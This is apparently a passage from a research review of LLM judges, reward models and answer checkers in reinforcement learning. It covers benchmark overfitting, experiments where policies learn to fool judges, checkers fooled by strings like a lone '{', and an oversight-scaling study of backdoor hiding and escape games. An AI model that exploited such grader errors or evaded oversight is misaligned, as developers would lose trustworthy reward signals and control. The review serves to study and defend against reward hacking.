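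In the table, only Prometheus clearly surpasses GPT-4 on familiar tests, although the abstracts of both the 2024 preprint and the 2025 published version describe the fine-tuned judges as doing so. The others come close to GPT-4 on their own tests but remain below it. Prometheus also had an advantage because GPT-4 produced both its training and test labels, in a format that Prometheus was trained on and the prompted GPT-4 was not.

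Fine-tuned judges lost little accuracy when the test set changed but the format stayed the same. On PandaLM's own test, JudgeLM did almost as well as PandaLM, and Auto-J did better. Accuracy fell sharply when the format changed. Prometheus was right on 24.6% of JudgeLM's pairs when it had to name the better answer, but on 54.2% when Huang and colleagues had it score each answer separately and compared the scores. More than half of its apparent failure was therefore due to the unfamiliar format, though 54.2% was still well below the other judges' accuracy on that test. On MT-Bench, which has multi-turn conversations, the four fine-tuned judges scored between 49% and 55%, compared with 67% for GPT-4.

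The result most relevant to optimization comes from LLMBar, a test whose four adversarial sets contain pairs in which the wrong answer looks better, for example because it is longer or more fluent. On these sets, the fine-tuned judges were right 17% to 47% of the time and GPT-4 was right 64% to 77% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. A judge that does much worse than guessing on these pairs consistently prefers polish to correctness, and a policy could learn to satisfy that preference. The fine-tuned judges were also weaker on LLMBar's ordinary pairs, scoring 53% to 70% against GPT-4's 93.5%.

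#### Judges as classifiers

Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning a language model on one task with one prompt template turns it into a task-specific classifier. Such a model labels familiar kinds of input but has largely lost the ability to follow new instructions.

To test this, they trained three new models on each judge's data: Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model that wrote its verdicts as text; the same model with a classification layer in place of text output; and DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller that only classifies. On JudgeLM's test, their accuracies were 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. On Prometheus's test, the three models' scores correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with each other but at only about 0.63 with GPT-4's.

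The near-equal accuracies suggest that the ability to write text added little on these tests. The correlations are weaker evidence, because models trained on the same labels should agree with each other. The judges' weak response to instructions is a better sign of lost generality. In detecting invented facts in answers to questions, Auto-J was right 58.3% of the time with a prompt specific to that task and 59.6% of the time with its usual general-purpose prompt. GPT-4 was right 72.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues also added worked examples to the prompts, which cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68% to 41%. GPT-4's accuracy fell too, from 76% to 65%, so that experiment doesn't separate the two kinds of judge very well.

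The judges' uncertainty gave some indication of when they were less reliable. On a set of safety questions, JudgeLM was right on 82.5% of a random half of the pairs, but on 95.1% of the half on which it was most confident, as measured by its token probabilities. This experiment didn't test whether confidence would remain a useful warning on answers that a policy had optimized.

This criticism applies only partly to newer fine-tuned graders. On *RewardBench 2*, which uses new user questions and answers from many different models, the Skywork models do much better than one would expect from a classifier overfitted to its own test set. But the benchmark has them score one answer at a time, which they were trained to do. It doesn't test whether they could apply a new rubric or switch to another format, and a model that outputs only a number cannot write explanations or verdicts at all. For generative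 judges, the more informative recent evidence is about what happens when the format stays the same but the answers get better.

### Better answers and unfamiliar questions

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, studied how well a judge trained on answers from current models would grade answers from future ones. They had nine open models answer each of a large set of olympiad-style math problems 20 times. The models fell into a weak group of four, which were right 17% to 26% of the time, and a strong group of five, which were right 42% to 50% of the time.

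The researchers then made pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer by the same model, so that a judge couldn't succeed by recognizing the better model's style. GPT-4o wrote sample judgments of these pairs. Each of three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B) was trained on the samples in three ways: by imitating the correct judgments, by DPO on correct and incorrect judgments, or by both. This gave nine judges trained on weak models' answers and nine on strong models' answers. A judge got credit for a pair only if it chose the right answer whichever was shown first, so random guessing would score 25%.

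The table gives the results for the combined training method, on questions that none of the judges had seen.

| Base model | Untuned, weak answers | Untuned, strong answers | Trained on weak, judging weak | Trained on weak, judging strong | Trained on strong, judging strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 27.8% | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8% | 29.1% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
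| Mistral-24B | 40.8% | 38.0% | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

All nine judges trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The untuned base models also did worse on the strong models' answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. Averaged over all the training methods, the loss was 3.6 points for the fine-tuned judges and 3.5 for the untuned models. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the answers themselves, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. Singh and colleagues instead present the drop as a failure of fine-tuned judges to generalize.

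The training answers still mattered. Judges retrained on strong answers scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on such answers than judges trained on weak ones. Eight of the nine retrained judges also scored higher on strong answers than on weak ones, the reverse of the pattern in the untuned models. The retrained judges lost little accuracy on weak answers, and some scored higher on them than judges trained on weak answers.

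Judges trained on weak answers still beat their untuned base models on strong answers by 6 to 28 points. The study doesn't test a prompted frontier judge on the same shift from weak to strong answers. GPT-4o supplied the training judgments, but the researchers don't report its accuracy on the test pairs. A frontier judge might start with higher accuracy, but it might also lose as many points or more when the answers improve.

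#### Familiar questions

Singh and colleagues found that fine-tuned judges were usually less accurate on unfamiliar questions. They compared each judge's accuracy on new answers to questions from its training data with its accuracy on new answers to new questions. Of 18 judge-and-data combinations in math, 17 were less accurate on the new questions, by 2.1 to 10.2 percentage points, and one was 0.6 points more accurate. The largest judge, Mistral-24B, had the largest drop, from 81.3% to 71.1%, when trained on strong answers by the combined method, though it was still the most accurate judge on the new questions.

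The new questions weren't inherently harder, since the untuned base models' accuracy changed by less than 2 points between the two sets. So this loss, unlike the one on stronger answers, comes from fine-tuning. The judges had learned something about the training questions, perhaps in some cases their solutions, that helped them judge any answer to those questions.

In reinforcement learning, a policy usually trains on a fixed list of prompts. A developer can fine-tune the grader on the same list, which should make it more accurate on those prompts than on a benchmark of new questions. That extra accuracy would disappear when the developer changed the prompts.

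On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 fields, the effects went in the same direction but were smaller. Judges trained on weak answers lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong ones, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. On new questions, judges lost 1.2 to 4.5 points. How long a grader stays accurate thus depends on the subject, and the math results may be among the worse ones.

These experiments probably understate the change that optimization causes, since nobody had selected the strong models' answers for fooling the judge.

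### Prompts can overfit too

Developers usually settle on a judge's prompt by trying several versions on a few labelled examples. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an attempt to calibrate a frontier model as a judge of code quality on a scale from 1 to 5. An automated loop repeatedly ran the judge, compared its scores with reference scores and revised the prompt. With the resulting prompt, the judge gave the same score as the reference on 80% of the 15 code directories used for calibration, but on 51.9% of the full set of 54.

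The gap is wider than it looks because the 54 include the original 15. If the judge still got 12 of those 15 right, it got only 16 of the other 39 right (41%).

Overfitting explains only part of that. Senior engineers scored the 15 directories, but a second model, tuned to imitate the engineers, scored the other 39, so the two sets differed in the source of their labels as well as in their code. Fifteen cases are also very few, with each one worth almost 7 points, and Wahi elsewhere gives the size of the calibration set as 10. This is a field report by a single engineer, and it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

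Wahi also found that rewriting the criteria achieved little. Over four rounds of changes to the rubric, including stricter definitions and score limits for known defects, exact agreement on the 54 directories fell as low as 42.6% and never exceeded the first version's 46.3%. It rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five directories, when the judge had to write its reasons before its score instead of after. This gain and Claude 3.5's nine-point drop under a different prompt suggest that a general judge's accuracy depends on both the model and the prompt, and that developers should test the two together on examples they didn't use to write the prompt.

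### From benchmark accuracy to trained policies

A more accurate grader does not reliably produce a better policy. The previous section reported weak correlations between grader accuracy and policy quality across 13 public reward models. Other experiments have found correlations ranging from strongly positive to negative, depending mostly on the amount of optimization and how accuracy was measured.

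A reward model's benchmark score is most closely related to its performance in best-of-n when n is small. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard benchmarks in math, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. A reward model's average score on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its choices. This is encouraging, but the two tasks are nearly the same, since *RewardBench 2* tests choosing one answer of four and this experiment tested choosing one of 16 from a fixed model.

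Benchmark scores were much less closely related to results when Malik and colleagues used 17 of their own reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The benchmark identified the reward models that were too poor to be useful, but above that level the score hardly mattered. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which removes any later decline from the comparison. A reward model that stayed reliable for the whole run could therefore look as good as one that failed halfway.

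Reward models with high benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy when they were fine-tuned from a different starting model or trained on different prompts from those in the PPO run. The policy came from the Tulu family, while the graders with a different starting model were fine-tuned from Llama Instruct. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a leading reward model to their own base model and prompts instead of downloading the finished grader. A frontier judge usually comes from a different family than the policy, but these experiments used only fine-tuned scalar graders, so it is unknown whether a mismatch also makes prompted judges less effective.

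Frick and colleagues are among the few who have used human judgment to measure the final policies. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored the answers. For each reward model, they paired the answer it scored highest on each prompt with a lower-scoring one, then trained a copy of the Llama model on those pairs with DPO. They put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 human votes.

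The best policy gained 38 points on the Arena's rating scale. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained model, though within the margin of error. Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies. The policy trained with a 340-billion-parameter reward model scored lowest, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model produced a much better policy than the 20-billion-parameter one from the same family.

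Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor of these results, with a correlation of up to 0.77. A grader's accuracy in ranking whole models, rather than single answers, predicted almost nothing. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results, but Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models that already did well on it, and a benchmark can easily lose its predictive power within such a narrow range. The correlation rose slightly, to 0.80, when the researchers gave more weight to each grader's worst categories than to its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain.

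All these figures are uncertain because they come from only nine reward models. A correlation of 0.77 across nine models is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95, and that range doesn't account for the many combinations of metrics and subjects the researchers compared. The training was also offline, which left less opportunity for overoptimization than GRPO or PPO would have.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy, and finds that reward models of similar accuracy can produce quite different policies. The strength of the correlation varied with how the researchers measured accuracy. Razin and colleagues point out that one reason to expect a weak correlation is that benchmarks test a grader on their own prompts and other models' answers, whereas in training it grades only the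 policy's answers to the developer's prompts. A developer can reduce that mismatch by measuring accuracy on a labelled sample of the policy's own outputs, but would need to renew the sample as the policy changed.

Neither Frick and colleagues' DPO experiment nor Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment included a prompted judge. Their correlations therefore describe differences among fine-tuned reward models and don't show how a point of accuracy gained from fine-tuning compares with a point gained from a larger model.

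## Larger and more capable judges: how soon and how deeply they are fooled

A developer using a prompted judge without fine-tuning it can change the prompt or switch models, and the obvious switch is to a larger model. That helps only to the extent that a policy takes longer to learn to fool a larger judge.

On the *judge account*, how soon a judge is fooled depends on its own skill at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a judge that holds up against a small policy should hold up about as well against a larger one. On the *gap account*, it depends on the judge's skill relative to the policy's, so a small judge may be good enough for a small policy, but the developer will need a better judge each time the policy improves.

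Most experiments can't separate the effect of the judge's skill from the effect of the gap in skill between judge and policy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as worst when the judge is weaker than the policy, and reports that a policy hacked a deliberately weakened judge faster. But weakening the judge while keeping the policy fixed changes the gap by the same amount, so both explanations predict this result. Separating them takes a crossed design, in which several policies train against several judges, so that some pairings have similar gaps but different judges and others have the same judge but different gaps.

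### Oversight as a function of ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put the question in a more general form. They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist an adversary, and gave each model a separate Elo rating (the rating system from chess) for each role. If the overseer's rating is E₁ and the adversary's is E₂, the overseer wins with probability

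1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)),

so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Between a floor and a ceiling, each rating is a straight line in the model's general ability g, which they measured by its Chatbot Arena rating:

E₁ = c₁ + m₁g₁ and E₂ = c₂ + m₂g₂.

The gap in general ability, g₂ − g₁, determines the outcome by itself only if the slopes m₁ and m₂ are equal. If m₂ is zero, only the overseer's ability matters, as in the judge account.

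The fitted slopes of rating against general ability differed by game. In debate, where the overseer judges an argument between two models, the overseer's rating rose with general ability and the adversary's stayed flat. The pattern was the same in a simulated escape attempt. When the adversary had to hide a backdoor in a computer program, its rating rose steeply and the overseer's hardly changed. More capable adversaries did better at this because they wrote working backdoors more often, not because they hid them better.

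Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight of an adversary 400 points higher in general ability than the overseer succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, where guessing gives 50%, and 9% to 14% of the time in the other games. These results are weak evidence about reward hacking, because the models only followed prompts and no adversary had thousands of attempts to learn one judge's weaknesses.

### Twelve pairings of judge and policy

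Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran the crossed design with actual training on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (0.5B and 1.5B). After brief fine-tuning on 2,000 worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively.

Eight general-purpose models with 0.6B to 8B parameters served as judges. Each judge read the problem and the policy's solution, but no reference answer, and judged whether the final answer was correct without giving any reasoning. The reward came from the judge's relative preference for "Yes" over "No", rescaled to match how often such answers were right before training. Wang trained each policy with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, with no KL penalty, and repeated each pairing two to four times.

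Before training, Wang set an acceptance threshold for each pairing so that the judge accepted 80% of right answers. Let F₀ be the share of wrong answers above that threshold at the start, and F the share above it later. The *fooled fraction* is

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀).

The value of h is 0 if the judge does no worse than at the start and 1 if it accepts every wrong answer. For example, the 3B Qwen judge accepted 26.5% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers at first and 86% late in training, so h was (0.86 − 0.265)/(1 − 0.265), or about 0.81.

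*Onset* is the first step at which h reaches 0.5 and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. Wang also reports onsets for a lower threshold of 0.3. The *plateau*, the value of h over steps 101 to 150, measures how deeply the policy has fooled the judge.

The judge's *AUC* (area under the curve) before training measures its skill. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. The capability gap is logit(AUC) − logit(policy accuracy), where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). A larger gap means the judge is further ahead of its policy.

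| Judge | Policy | AUC | Gap | Step at h = 0.3 | Step at h = 0.5 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 1.8 | 14 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.3 | 17 | 21 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 2.4 | 17 | 26 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 1.0 | 23 | 37 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 2.7 | 49 | 192 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 1.5 | 45 | 90 | 0.41 |
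| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 1.9 | 19 | 39 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.4 | 34 | 46 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 2.4 | 23 | 44 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 1.9 | 13 | 19 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 2.3 | 17 | 25 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.4 | 18 | 30 | 0.98 |

The 0.5B policy reached the halfway threshold (0.5) for fooling the 1.5B, 3B and 7B Qwen judges at about steps 19, 26 and 192, and fooling leveled off at 0.98, 0.82 and 0.37. The figure of 192 is an estimate from a statistical model, because three of the four 7B runs ended without reaching the threshold. It also overstates how much more slowly the 7B judge was fooled. Because that judge's plateau is below 0.5, whether and when a run reaches 0.5 depends mostly on how deeply the judge is fooled. At a threshold of 0.3, the onsets were steps 14, 17 and 49, so the 7B judge still held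 out clearly longer, but by a much smaller margin.

The 7B judge isn't reliable either, even with a plateau of 0.37. It accepted 16% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers before training and 47% at the plateau.

#### Testing the gap account

Before running the 3B Qwen judge, Wang picked two comparisons in which the gap account and the judge account predict different results. One compares the 0.5B policy and 3B Qwen judge (gap 2.4) with the 1.5B policy and 7B Qwen judge (gap 1.5). The gap account predicts that the 3B judge will last at least as long, because it is further ahead of its policy. Instead, its policy half-fooled it 3.5 times sooner and reached the lower threshold 2.6 times sooner, and the plateau was 0.40 higher. The 3B judge also failed after its policy had changed less, at a KL divergence of 5 to 7 instead of 14 to 16.

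The other comparison is between the 0.5B policy with the 1.5B Qwen judge (gap 1.8) and the 1.5B policy with the 3B Qwen judge (gap 1.0). Again, the pairing with the larger gap reached the half-fooled threshold sooner, by a factor of 1.9, and its plateau was 0.32 higher.

In both comparisons the faster policy is the 0.5B one, so part of the difference could come from the policy. Four judges graded both policies, and on the gap account each should have failed sooner against the 1.5B policy. Three of them reached both thresholds later against it. The 7B Qwen judge reached the half-fooled threshold sooner against the 1.5B policy, but it reached 0.3 at nearly the same time against both. Its two plateaus also became equal, at 0.37, after Wang corrected for right answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong.

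Across all 12 pairings, the plateau had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Its correlation with the gap was −0.30, with an interval that included zero. Onset at the 0.3 threshold had correlations of 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the gap, and both intervals included zero.

These figures support the judge account over the gap account, but Wang concedes that they don't formally separate the two for either pace or depth. By definition, the gap is the logit of AUC minus a constant for each policy, and there were only two policies. AUC also depends on the policy being judged. All four shared judges had a lower AUC on the 1.5B policy's answers than on the 0.5B policy's, much as the untuned judges of Singh and colleagues did worse on stronger models' answers.

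The experiment also barely tests the case that worries Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge is weaker than the policy. Only Qwen3-0.6B was smaller than the policy it graded, and it solved nearly as many of the held-out problems (58.5% versus 61%). The 1.5B policy fooled Qwen3-0.6B about as deeply as it fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge, and no sooner.

Both accounts may leave out something that matters. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) treats the risk as depending on both the policy and the judge, since a policy can exploit a judge's error only if it sometimes writes the kind of answer that triggers that error.

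#### What the policies learned

None of the judges made the policies noticeably better at math. In every pairing of policy and judge, average accuracy on held-out problems peaked less than 4 percentage points above its starting value, and under the weaker judges it then fell. The 0.5B policy started at 33% and ended at 25% under the 3B Qwen judge and 9% under the 1.5B one. Over the run with the 3B judge, the share of the policy's answers to these problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%.

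Accuracy during training looked better than this, and a developer could easily have mistaken it for progress. The training answers were sampled at random, and the policies were learning to produce their most likely answer more consistently. After 50 steps under the 3B Qwen judge, the accuracy of the 1.5B policy's sampled answers had risen by 23 points, but its accuracy when it always chose the most likely token had risen by only 3.5 points, which could be chance.

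To test whether the judges were the problem, Wang repeated the training with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The 1.5B policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so it could learn from this recipe when the reward was correct. Training with the 7B Qwen judge had left its accuracy at 61%, where it started, even though that judge was comparatively hard to fool. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points with the correct reward, with an interval that included zero, so its lack of progress under the judges is not evidence against them.

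The experiment therefore measures how quickly and how far a policy exploits errors that the judge already makes. This is narrower than what the curves of Gao and colleagues show, in which quality first rises and then falls. The exploits were ordinary wrong solutions. In one that the 7B Qwen judge accepted, the policy worked out every earlier step correctly and then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Of 220 accepted wrong answers, 127 set the problem up wrongly and 54 contained an arithmetic slip. They were mostly shorter than the wrong answers that the judges rejected, so the policy wasn't fooling the judges by writing longer answers.

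#### Families of judges

Within each family, the larger judge had the lower plateau, in line with what Gao and colleagues found for fine-tuned reward models. For the 0.5B policy, the plateau was 0.16 lower with the 8B Llama judge than with the 3B, and 0.14 lower with the 7B OLMo-2 judge than with the 1B, though the interval for the OLMo-2 difference just touched zero. The two judges in each family also came from different releases, so size may not be the only cause.

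Across model families, a judge's size was a poor predictor of how deeply it was fooled. Among judges with 7B or 8B parameters, the plateau was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2. The policy fooled the 7B OLMo-2 judge about as deeply as it fooled the 3B Qwen judge.

AUC before training predicted the plateau better than parameter count did. Wang fit a line to the first eight pairings to predict plateau from AUC, then trained the 0.5B policy against three new judges. AUC ranked the three correctly, which would happen by chance one time in six. The line's prediction was off by 0.02 for the 8B Llama judge and by 0.16 for the 7B OLMo-2 judge. For a developer choosing among general judges, measuring AUC on the starting policy's own answers seems more useful than comparing parameter counts.

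These results come from 12 pairings, two weak policies and one easy task, with judges that couldn't reason before answering. The largest judge had 8B parameters and was far from the frontier. A frontier model could solve nearly all of these problems and would probably be much harder to fool on them, but we can infer little from that about problems near the limit of its ability. The plateaus may not be final, since the 0.5B policy continued to fool the 3B Llama judge more deeply after step 150.

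### Larger models as policies and judges

On the same problems, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used a single Qwen3 model as both policy and judge and trained it by DPO on its own verdicts. The policy had to answer without extended reasoning. Training raised the share of wrong answers that the original judge accepted from 65% to 89% for the 4B model, from 44% to 93% for the 8B and from 60% to 89% for the 14B.

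Using a larger judge evidently gave no protection when the policy was scaled up with it, as one would expect on the gap account. The result is also consistent with the judge account, because the larger judges were only slightly more skilled to begin with. On the 4B policy's early answers, the 4B judge accepted right answers 31 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and the 14B judge 38 points more often.

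Zhou also had the 14B judge grade answers from the 4B policy that had trained with itself as the judge. The 14B judge accepted 77% of the wrong answers, up from 57% at the start, although the policy had never trained against it. A larger judge from the same family is therefore a doubtful way to check whether a policy has fooled a smaller one.

A larger judge did help when the policy was held fixed. Zhou had a 1.7B model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and let a judge choose among them. When the 1.7B model judged its own programs, the share of chosen programs it accepted was 59 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. With an 8B judge, the gap was 38 points. When the judges had to write their own solution before grading, the gap fell to 23 points for the 8B judge but rose to 64 for the 1.7B judge, whose solutions were mostly wrong. The benefit of size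 therefore depends partly on whether the prompt makes the judge solve the problem itself.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used larger models and open-ended questions. They trained a 7B policy on medical and science questions with rubrics. The judge for each run was either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B, which was the stronger grader on their tests. At regular intervals, they asked three frontier models whether the answers really met the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit.

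In the medical runs, the share of new credits that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers then trained 14B and 32B policies against GPT-4o-mini, and that share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. On the gap account, the larger policies should have exploited the judge faster or further. Each setup had only one training run, but the result agrees with Wang's and covers a wider range of policy sizes.

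### When a 30B judge hardly beat a 1.5B one

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, found almost no benefit from a larger judge. They trained a 1.5B Qwen2.5 policy with four different judges, one of them a frozen copy of the policy, and tested it on four sets of medical and scientific questions. The judge answered true or false for each criterion in a rubric, and their method divided the reward among the answer's tokens according to how strongly each one influenced the verdict.

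| Test set | Before training | Qwen2.5-1.5B judge (copy of the policy) | Qwen2.5-7B judge | Llama-3.1-8B judge | Qwen3-30B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 32.2 | 44.5 | 45.3 | 43.7 | 45.9 |
| RaR-Medicine | 27.7 | 35.5 | 36.6 | 34.5 | 36.3 |
| ResearchQA | 41.2 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 56.8 | 55.4 |
| RaR-Science | 36.2 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 43.6 | 43.5 |

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, replacing the 1.5B judge with the 30B one raised the trained policy's score from 44.5 to 45.9. Training with the 1.5B judge had already produced about 90% of the improvement over the untrained policy. With 500 test questions, differences of a point or so may be noise.

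Zhang and colleagues don't test why judge size mattered so little, so any explanation is an inference. Rubrics may make judging easy enough for a small model. Checking whether an answer recommends seeing a doctor takes less skill than checking whether a chain of arithmetic is right. But rubrics can't be the whole explanation, because Mahmoud and colleagues also used them and found a large difference between their two judges.

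The 30B judge may also have been less skilled than its size suggests. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate judges with their frontier panel on medical rubrics. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3B of its parameters per token, agreed with the panel on 61.9% of criteria and was far too generous. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B agreed on 90.4%. If the 30B judge in *Grad2Reward* was similarly generous, the comparison varied the judges' size much more than their skill.

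The measure of success could also have hidden a difference. Wang counted the judge's wrong acceptances, as did Mahmoud and colleagues, while Zhang and colleagues compared final scores from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a close relative of the largest training judge. If that model is as lenient as the one Mahmoud and colleagues tested, it would credit many of the same unmet criteria as the small judges and make the policies look more alike than they were.

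Finally, training may have ended before the small judge's errors mattered. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved on HealthBench until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving to the end. A comparison that stopped near step 200 would have shown a much smaller difference between the two judges.

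## Fine-tuned answer checkers and the strings that fool them

The judges in Wang's experiments had to assess solutions without a reference answer. An *answer checker* has the reference answer in its prompt and only has to determine whether the policy's answer means the same thing. Some checkers accept a lone "{" as correct, even though having the reference should make them much harder to fool. A policy can learn to output only that character.

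### A better checker that gave worse training

Many developers check math answers with a rule-based program. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular ones. (This is not the Huang team that ran four judges on one another's tests.) When these programs accepted a math answer, it was right about 99% of the time or more. But they rejected correct answers in unexpected forms, such as 45° when the reference was π/4. One of the two better programs recognized 88% to 95% of the right answers on four math datasets, but only 47% on a set of science questions.

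To recover correct answers that the rules wrongly reject, the researchers built a hybrid checker. It applies the rules first, then uses a language model to recheck only the rejected answers. However, any wrong answer the model accepts earns the full reward.

Their first choice for the second opinion was a general reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They also sampled several judgments of each answer from this model, kept those that matched GPT-4o's verdict, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on about 20,000 of them. Among answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the model accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%.

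They then used GRPO to train a 7B base model against each checker, mainly on the math dataset DeepScaleR. The table gives results for the best checkpoint of each run. The first two result columns are averages over six math benchmarks, and the last is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

| Checker | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 (math) | Trained on WebInstruct-Verified (science) |
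|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and the untuned 1.5B model | 57.3 | not run | not run |
| Rules and its fine-tuned version | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rules and General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

Adding the untuned model to the rules raised the average on DeepScaleR from 55.0 to 57.3. Adding the fine-tuned version raised it only to 55.6, even though that version had done better on labelled answers.

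These figures come from the best checkpoints, so they don't show what happened afterwards. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 training questions as a gold standard. For about 450 steps, the fine-tuned checker's reward stayed close to GPT-4o's. Then the checker's reward jumped, GPT-4o's fell steeply, and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed. The two rewards diverged at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and at about step 200 on the science questions.

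The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as "{", or a long string of random characters. In one example, the reference answer was 0.3. The checker interpreted the "{" as the set {0.3}, treated a set containing one number as equivalent to that number, and accepted the answer. In another, it copied the random characters into its reasoning and then marked them as equivalent to the reference.

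The last row of the table suggests that fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the reward hacking. General-Verifier, another team's checker, is also a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was fine-tuned for the task and reasons before giving its verdict. Huang and colleagues found no reward hacking in any of the three runs that used it.

### Random errors and errors that a policy can trigger

A checker's error rate says little about training unless one knows whether the policy can cause the errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, draw this distinction in a survey of 58 studies. Suppose a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, at random. Right answers then earn 0.9 on average and wrong answers 0.2. The difference between the two is

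J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

where ρ⁺ is the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ is the share of right answers that the checker rejects. Here J is 0.7. As long as J is positive, learning mostly goes in the right direction, only more slowly. In one experiment in the survey, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a 7B policy still reached 72.0% on a math test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. There are limits, however. A Llama policy collapsed with only 30% flipped.

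A policy can learn to trigger a systematic error in a checker. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker wrongly rewarded the word "python", and the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When the trigger was "Certainly" at the start of an answer, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because using it earned too little reward compared with ordinary answers.

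A string such as "{" can also fool a checker on almost any question. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies this property by making a checker accept certain wrong strings and varying how many prompts share the same string, while holding the false-positive rate fixed. Sharing suppressed reward hacking in some cases and amplified it in others, so the false-positive rate alone doesn't determine how much reward hacking occurs.

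### Which loophole a policy finds first

Lyu and colleagues tried to predict, before any training, which of a checker's errors a policy would exploit. They calculated each pattern's *exposure*, the number of rewards it can expect to collect per step at the start of training:

exposure = N · p · f

N is the number of samples per step, p is the share of the starting policy's samples that consist of the pattern, and f is the checker's false-positive rate on the pattern.

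Their training used 256 samples per step. If 2% of those samples were "{", each step would include about five of them. The fine-tuned checker of Huang and colleagues accepted "{" on 63% of problems, so it would reward about 3.2 of them per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.63). Its untuned base model accepted "{" on 13% of problems, so it would reward about 0.7.

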